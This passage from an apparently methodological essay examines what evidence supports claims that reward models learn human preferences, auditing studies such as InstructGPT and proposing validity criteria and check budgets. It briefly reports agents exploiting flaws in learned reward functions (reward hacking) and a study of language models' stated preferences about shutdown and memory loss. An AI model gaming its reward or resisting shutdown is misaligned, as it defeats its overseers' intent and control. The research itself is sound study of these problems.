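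Ma and colleagues conclude that scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with results in use, but the rank correlations are 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training. These are higher than for two earlier benchmarks. However, with only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The paper's narrow margins of error show how precisely the researchers measured each reward model's accuracy, not how well accuracy predicts usefulness.

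The language model that judged the results agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. That was an easy test, because one answer in each pair was written to avoid the user's points. None of the users judged the answers, so even the good results support only the claim that a system covers points on a written list.

### Training a fresh agent on a frozen score

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a robot and its reward function are trained together. When the robot exploits a mistake in the reward function, people see clips of the behaviour and can correct the mistake through new comparisons. The robot's good behaviour at the end may therefore depend on these corrections during training, and not only on the final reward function. To check, researchers can freeze the finished reward function and train a new agent on it from scratch. The agents in the maze experiment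 by Gleave and colleagues failed a test of this kind.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran the test on a simulated two-legged running robot. A program supplied the comparisons, using the true reward function and the Bradley–Terry model. They varied how much the original robot practised while the reward function was being trained, but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original robot ran better, but new robots trained on its reward function ran worse.

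The researchers suspect the choice of clips was the cause. A robot that practises a lot soon runs well, so most comparisons are between two good clips. The reward function then learns little about how to get from flailing to running, which a new robot has to do. An engineer who judged the reward functions by the original robot's performance would have picked the worst one.

A second experiment shows how a frozen score can fail. An agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the other room, so the data barely constrained the scores there, and some learned reward functions scored parts of that room higher than anywhere in the rewarded room. Some new agents went there and earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five separately trained reward functions, these falsely high scores shrank and every new agent did at least as well as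 the original. The simulations are simple, and the researchers do not know whether averaging works on larger problems.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports better results. New agents trained on its repaired reward functions were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, an agent's performance got worse when it trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair. Reports of retraining tests should therefore state how long the new agent trained.

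### A short test that certifies agreement

All these tests sample a system's behaviour, so the system can still go wrong in an untested case. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a test that could rule this out and that any robot could take, like a driving test. They call a robot aligned if its behaviour is the best possible under the person's reward function.

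They assume that the reward functions of both the person and the robot are weighted sums of the same features. For each situation, a program works out which actions are best for the person and which are worse. Each such pair sets a condition that the robot's weights have to meet:

(robot's weights) × (feature totals after the better action − feature totals after the worse one) > 0

If the robot's weights meet all these conditions, everything it considers best is also best for the person. Many conditions follow from others, so the program can drop them. In one example, a robot on an island has to reach a green square without entering the water. It is enough to ask whether the robot prefers reaching the green square to crossing more land, and whether it prefers crossing land to entering water. Any robot that answers both questions correctly will behave correctly from every square.

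This proof assumes the robot is rational, meaning it always does what is best according to its own reward function. Brown and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, no finite number of observed actions can certify exact agreement. For example, a robot that picks between two actions at random will pass a ten-question test about once in 1,000 attempts.

The assumption of shared features is harder to defend. Suppose the robot's reward function also includes a bonus for crossing flower beds, and the test island has no flower beds. The robot still gives both correct answers, and the tester has no reason to ask about flowers. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be complex and even come from a neural network, and that robots can sometimes detect when a person's feedback depends on a feature they lack. Such detection doesn't help in this example, because the robot has the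 extra feature, not the person.

The test also requires an estimate of the person's weights. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues inferred the weights from answers to comparison questions and built the test from the same answers. One six-question test classified every reward function correctly when the answers came from a simulated person, but a pilot test using real people's answers was 72% accurate. A pass certifies agreement with the inferred weights, so if the inference is wrong, a reward function can pass without matching the person's actual weights.

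Engineers can also look inside a reward function for features that nobody thought to test. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward functions trained on pictures of a grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. The maps suggested one reward function had learned a different rule, and further tests showed it would send an agent to an object that destroys goals, for which the true reward is 0.

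Inspection is most useful when it reveals a fault like this, because researchers can then build a situation that confirms it. Finding nothing wrong is much weaker evidence, because a saliency map covers only the pictures someone chose to examine and shows where the network is sensitive, not what rule it follows.

### Whether a score has to work everywhere

Engineers can fairly object that a score only has to work where they use it. If a company picks the best of 16 answers, it doesn't matter how well the score would pick from a million. McKinney and colleagues partly agree, saying that someone who only needs a robot to work passably in its training environment can keep the robot and throw away the reward function.

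The score keeps rising after people's opinion of the results starts to fall, so engineers can find where the usable range ends only by having people judge results at several levels of optimisation. A limit found for one language model and one set of prompts may not hold for others.

More data extends the range slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, judged by a much larger reward model instead of people. They measured the largest gain each model could produce through best-of-N. The gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by about 40%. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but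 growth in proportion to the number of comparisons fitted badly.

A company that relies on this objection concedes that the score may be wrong outside the tested range. It can still claim that this chatbot, trained this far on this score, gives answers that these people prefer, but not that the score captures their preferences. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward function cannot train a new agent should not count as learning a reward function. That standard is too strict for a guidance claim about the original agent, but reasonable for a ranking claim.

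Claims about reward models that engineers publish for download are the hardest to defend. Users choose the language model, the prompts and the amount of training, so the publisher cannot know in advance the range of conditions in which the reward model has to work.

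## Criteria for the claim, applied to two published studies

A company that publishes a reward model for download has to say what the model has learned, and the evidence it needs depends on which of the four claims it makes. The table below is a new proposal, not an established standard. "Necessary" means a reader should not accept the claim without this evidence, "Helps" means the evidence makes the claim more credible, and a dash means the claim does not depend on it.

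| Evidence | Response claim | Ranking claim | Guidance claim | Value claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people answer about their own preferences | Real people necessary, any topic | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| The authors name the people and the kind of question | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| The model predicts new answers to the same kind of question | Necessary | Necessary | Helps | Helps |
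| Answers are stable on repeated and reworded items | Helps | Necessary | Helps | Necessary |
| The choice model does better than its rivals | – | Necessary | Helps | Necessary |
| The score does not just track correlated features | Helps | Necessary | Helps | Necessary |
| The model predicts answers to a different kind of question | – | Necessary | Helps | Necessary |
| The same people approve of behaviour trained on the score | – | Helps | Necessary | Necessary |
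| People endorse the result on reflection | – | – | Helps | Necessary |
| The result transfers to other areas of life | – | Helps | Helps | Necessary |

### Reasons for each row

Simulated drivers and language models that imitate raters can show that an algorithm works, but not what anyone prefers. Evidence for a response claim has to come from real people, though they may be applying someone else's standard. The other three claims are about what people prefer, so at least the data that tests them has to come from people reporting their own preferences.

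All four claims are about particular people, so a reader can't check them without knowing who those people were and what the researchers asked them. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) likewise recommends specifying the population and context along with the concept.

A response claim means that the model can predict new answers of the same kind, and a model with a correct ranking should be able to do this too. Accurate prediction matters less for a value claim because people sometimes choose against their values. For example, a model that had captured Ana's wish to get some sleep might wrongly predict that she will stop watching after three episodes.

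If people's answers change when researchers ask again, there may be no ranking to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should settle whether such a ranking exists before deciding how to combine different people's answers. A response claim can still hold when answers are unstable, since a model may correctly predict that people will split evenly. A guidance claim can also hold, because pure guessing would not produce a win rate far from 50%.

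The choice model matters for a ranking claim because a wrong model can produce a wrong ranking even from consistent answers. It matters for a value claim because someone has to decide which choices were mistakes. For a response claim, any formula that predicts well is good enough.

A score that tracks length or dark posters can predict most choices and still rank options wrongly whenever the option with more of that feature is not the one people prefer. New questions test a response claim only if such cases are more common among them than among the old questions.

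A ranking that predicts only the kind of answer used to fit it adds nothing to a response claim. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) similarly distinguish between predicting new data of the same kind and predicting other things that should be related to the construct. One of their examples is software that predicts patients' future health-care costs to decide who needs extra care. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health, because people with less access to care have lower costs for the same needs. The software used cost to represent need, much as a film service might use clicks to represent preference.

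Approval by the same people directly tests a guidance claim if they compare the trained system with a reasonable alternative. It is weaker evidence for a ranking claim, because a system can please people and still rank most of the options it never uses in the wrong order. Reflection and transfer are necessary for a value claim because they are part of what the claim means.

Meeting every necessary criterion does not prove a claim. Jacobs and Wallach describe construct validity as "always a matter of degree", so authors should report the measured result for each criterion as well as whether the claim meets it. When chance is 50%, correctly predicting 75% of answers to a new kind of question is much better evidence than predicting 55%.

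### Two audits

In the table below, a study passes a criterion if it supplies the required evidence and fails if its design or results rule that evidence out.

| Evidence | Yuan and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Own preferences of real people | Fail: the experimenters assigned the values | Pass for labelers, fail for customers |
| Named people and questions | Pass: students at two universities, one game | Pass: about 40 contractors, mostly customers' prompts |
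| Same kind of question | Not tested | Pass: 69.6% on labelers left out of training |
| Stability | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rival choice models | Not tested | Not tested |
| Correlated features | Not tested | Not tested |
| Different kind of question | Not tested on participants' own answers | Not tested |
| Approval of trained behaviour | Not tested | Pass: 85% over GPT-3 |
| Endorsement on reflection | Not tested | Not tested |
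| Transfer to other areas of life | Not tested | Not tested |

The next table sets each paper's own wording beside the strongest sentence that its evidence supports.

| Study | Its own wording | Strongest supported sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | "the robots can infer the human user's values" | After about 16 rounds of feedback from students playing one game, the program put roughly 60% to 75% of pairs of goals in the order the experimenters had assigned. |
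| Ouyang and colleagues | "aligning language models with user intent" | Contractors whom OpenAI hired and instructed preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. |

With small changes, the robot-scout study could have tested a claim about what the students themselves valued. During the game, the students moved four sliders to show what they thought the scouts cared about. The researchers could have used the same sliders before the game to record each student's own priorities, then compared the program's estimate with those priorities.

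The robot-scout study also needed a check on correlated features. A move towards a suspicious device usually also reveals new tiles, so a participant who accepts the move may care about either devices or exploration. Maps where these goals conflict would show whether the program can distinguish them.

Yuan and colleagues had 148 participants after attention checks, then removed those whose alignment results were unusually high or low, which left 135. Removing people based on the result being studied can shift the averages in either direction, so the figures for all 148 would be more informative.

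InstructGPT meets the necessary criteria for a response claim and a guidance claim about its labelers. The users the abstract mentions were also a narrow group, because OpenAI admitted most customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees.

The size of the InstructGPT dataset is weak evidence that labelers' judgments were stable. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. Comparisons from one ranking are always consistent with each other, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Showing labelers some of the same prompts a week later would have tested stability.

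Ouyang and colleagues could also have checked, without collecting new data, whether the reward model's scores predicted labelers' 1-to-7 ratings of the quality of individual answers. These ratings are a somewhat different kind of response from the rankings.

### Wording for studies with less evidence

Many papers report only one kind of result. The middle column below gives wording they can safely use, with numbers from the film service, InstructGPT and the drilling study.

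| What the study has | What it can say | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | "Our model predicts which of two films these subscribers will play 75% of the time." | "Our model has learned what subscribers like." |
| Rater agreement only | "Two raters who followed our instructions picked the same answer 73% of the time." | "Our data capture human preferences." |
| Types only | "We sorted 18 people's demonstrations into two drilling orders, and an expert's labels agreed with 96.5% of the program's." | "Workers have two kinds of preference." |

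The safe sentences name the people, the task and the response. They are longer than the alternatives, but an accurate title can still be short. "Predicting which film subscribers play" is only one word longer than "Learning human film preferences".

### What the checks cost

Most of these checks are cheap compared with collecting the original data. To estimate a rate p to within a margin e with 95% confidence, researchers need about this many independent items:

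1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Suppose raters contradict themselves on about 20% of repeated items. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 repeats. The estimate would be informative but imprecise. If all the contradictions come from guessing, a rate of 15% to 25% means that raters guess on 30% to 50% of items.

Repeats from the same rater are not independent, because some raters are more careless than others. If each rater repeats m items, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same rater, researchers should multiply the number of items by:

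1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 10 repeats per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the required total rises from 246 to 467. A team of 40 raters, about the size of OpenAI's, would need about 15 repeats each. With fewer than 25 raters, no number of repeats would be enough to generalise to other raters with a margin of 5 points, because the result would depend too much on which raters were chosen. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that researchers should replace with an estimate from a pilot. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe regression models that divide the variation in benchmark results among its sources, and researchers could use similar models here.

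The budget below assumes 10 answers per rater for each check, a correlation of 0.1, and $0.50 per answer. The last three checks need more answers because estimating a rate near 70% takes a larger sample than estimating one near 20%.

| Check | Answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat pairs with the order swapped | 470 | $235 |
| Reword the question | 470 | $235 |
| Use pairs that separate a correlated feature from the content | 620 | $310 |
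| Ask a different kind of question | 620 | $310 |
| Compare the trained system with an alternative | 620 | $310 |
| Total | 2,800 | $1,400 |

For a project that already pays $5,000 for 10,000 ratings, this adds 28% to that amount. The budget excludes the cost of preparing the items and training the systems. Researchers can test rival choice models without collecting more ratings, by fitting each model to the original choices and seeing which best predicts answers to the different kind of question.

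A team that can run only one check on a ranking claim should test it with a different kind of question. This check can reveal unstable answers, a wrong choice model or a correlated feature, although a poor result won't show which of these caused it.

### Crossing several instruments

A more thorough version has the same people judge the same items with several instruments. For example, raters could judge the helpfulness and the politeness of 50 chatbot answers, first with sliders and then by ranking. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such results. Under one rule, helpfulness on the slider should correlate more strongly with helpfulness in the rankings than with politeness on the slider. The 1934 ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty violate this rule badly.

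*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) uses a crossed design to study the preferences of language models rather than people. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and losing memory between conversations, using five kinds of prompt. Some prompts had the model choose between two outcomes, and others had it say how much of one outcome it would trade for another. Three models gave too few usable answers, which left five for the main analysis.

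Only 12.4% of the variation in preferences between models held across the five kinds of prompt. The other 87.6% depended on which kind Hung used. In simulated data where the kind of prompt made no difference, the share that depended on the prompt rarely exceeded 36.5%. Averaging over all five kinds gave a reliability of 0.35 for a model's ranking of the outcomes. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single kind of prompt would give about 0.10, and reaching 0.8 would take about 38 kinds.

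People may be far more consistent than these models. In PRISM-X, ratings and prices usually indicated the same favourite. But a researcher who reports the result from one instrument as a person's preference assumes that the choice of instrument makes little difference. A crossed design can test that assumption.

Researchers can also compare such measures with behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares language models' answers about themselves with people's ratings of how the models behaved, and reports a gap between the two. A preference study could check whether people whose fitted scores favour short answers stop reading long ones.

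### Published guidance

Most guidance on validity in AI evaluation is about tests of what AI systems can do, so researchers have to adapt it for claims about people. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) has the framework closest to this section's criteria. It separates criteria, which researchers can measure directly, from constructs. In those terms, a response claim is about a criterion, and ranking and value claims are about constructs. A guidance claim is close to a criterion, because researchers can ask people directly which system they prefer.

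Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what researchers measured. They treat a high score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, as fairly good evidence that a system can answer similar multiple-choice questions, but weak evidence that it can reason in general. They grade each claim as reasonable, to be treated with caution, or insufficiently supported.

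They also warn that "Validity is not a checklist", and the criteria proposed here are open to that criticism. A researcher could repeat just ten items and still tick the stability row. Reporting the sample size and result beside each pass makes this easier to spot, but readers must still judge whether the evidence is good enough.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight than the criteria here on defining a concept before measuring it. This lets people without technical training help debate the definition. Raters could help decide whether "helpful" includes comforting someone, for example. The criteria here take a definition for granted, so a study could meet all of them with a definition that its own raters would reject.

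Wallach and colleagues, Salaudeen and colleagues, and Jacobs and Wallach all follow Messick in treating the consequences of using a measurement as part of its validity. The proposed criteria leave consequences out, because a claim about what people prefer can be true even if acting on it would harm them. Anyone deciding whether to use a system should still consider the consequences. Wallach and colleagues sensibly call for stronger evidence when the stakes are high, so a hospital should require stronger evidence than a film service.

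Bean and colleagues offer benchmark builders a checklist based on their review. One item is to control for unrelated skills, such as producing an answer in the required format. This is similar to checking for correlated features.

There is less official guidance on when a result justifies a claim. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST acknowledged in early 2026 that consistent practices to support validity "are only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. A NIST draft from August 2026 would have organisations tie their tests to stated "measurement concepts", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That would at least make it easier to compare a test with the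 claim based on it.

### Objections to the criteria

A response claim has only three necessary criteria, and many published studies meet them. PRISM-X meets the necessary criteria for a modest guidance claim. Its participants rated answers for themselves, and two years later they chose the model adapted to their ratings more often than the original model.

None of the studies described here meets every necessary criterion for a ranking claim or a value claim. For ranking claims, the budget suggests that this is mostly because researchers have not run the checks. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that different groups can validate a claim over several studies, though for preferences those studies would need to examine the same score and similar people.

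Engineers may reply, often rightly, that a useful system doesn't need any claim about preferences. A company can sell a writing assistant that customers like without knowing why they like it. Salaudeen and colleagues cite a similar view in psychology, that a test that reliably predicts an outcome is valid for that use even if nobody agrees on what it measures.

However, "customers like it" is itself a guidance claim, and it needs evidence that customers prefer the system to an alternative. Engineers who don't need a stronger claim have no reason to write that the system has learned human values. If they write this to make the result sound more important, readers can fairly ask for evidence that it has.

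The hardest objection is to the reflection requirement, which may seem impossible to meet because nobody can observe what a person would think after learning every relevant fact and considering every argument.

Researchers can still observe limited reflection. They could show Ana a year of recommendations, explain how the service chose them, and give her arguments for and against its approach. They could ask for her verdict then and again a few weeks later. They could also give other users the same arguments in a different order. Verdicts that stay stable and don't depend on the order would be evidence of endorsement, although further facts could change them.

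People's values can be measured consistently. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 100 people answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values, divided into three blocks. Across four broad groups of values, reliability ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 for a single block and from 0.85 to 0.94 for all three together. The study also reports that talking with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards personal concerns, so researchers should not rely on a verdict that people give straight after using the chatbot they are judging.

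If researchers cannot measure even limited reflection, they have no evidence for a value claim and should not make one. If people's verdicts keep changing with the order of the arguments, those people may have no single reflective view for a system to learn.
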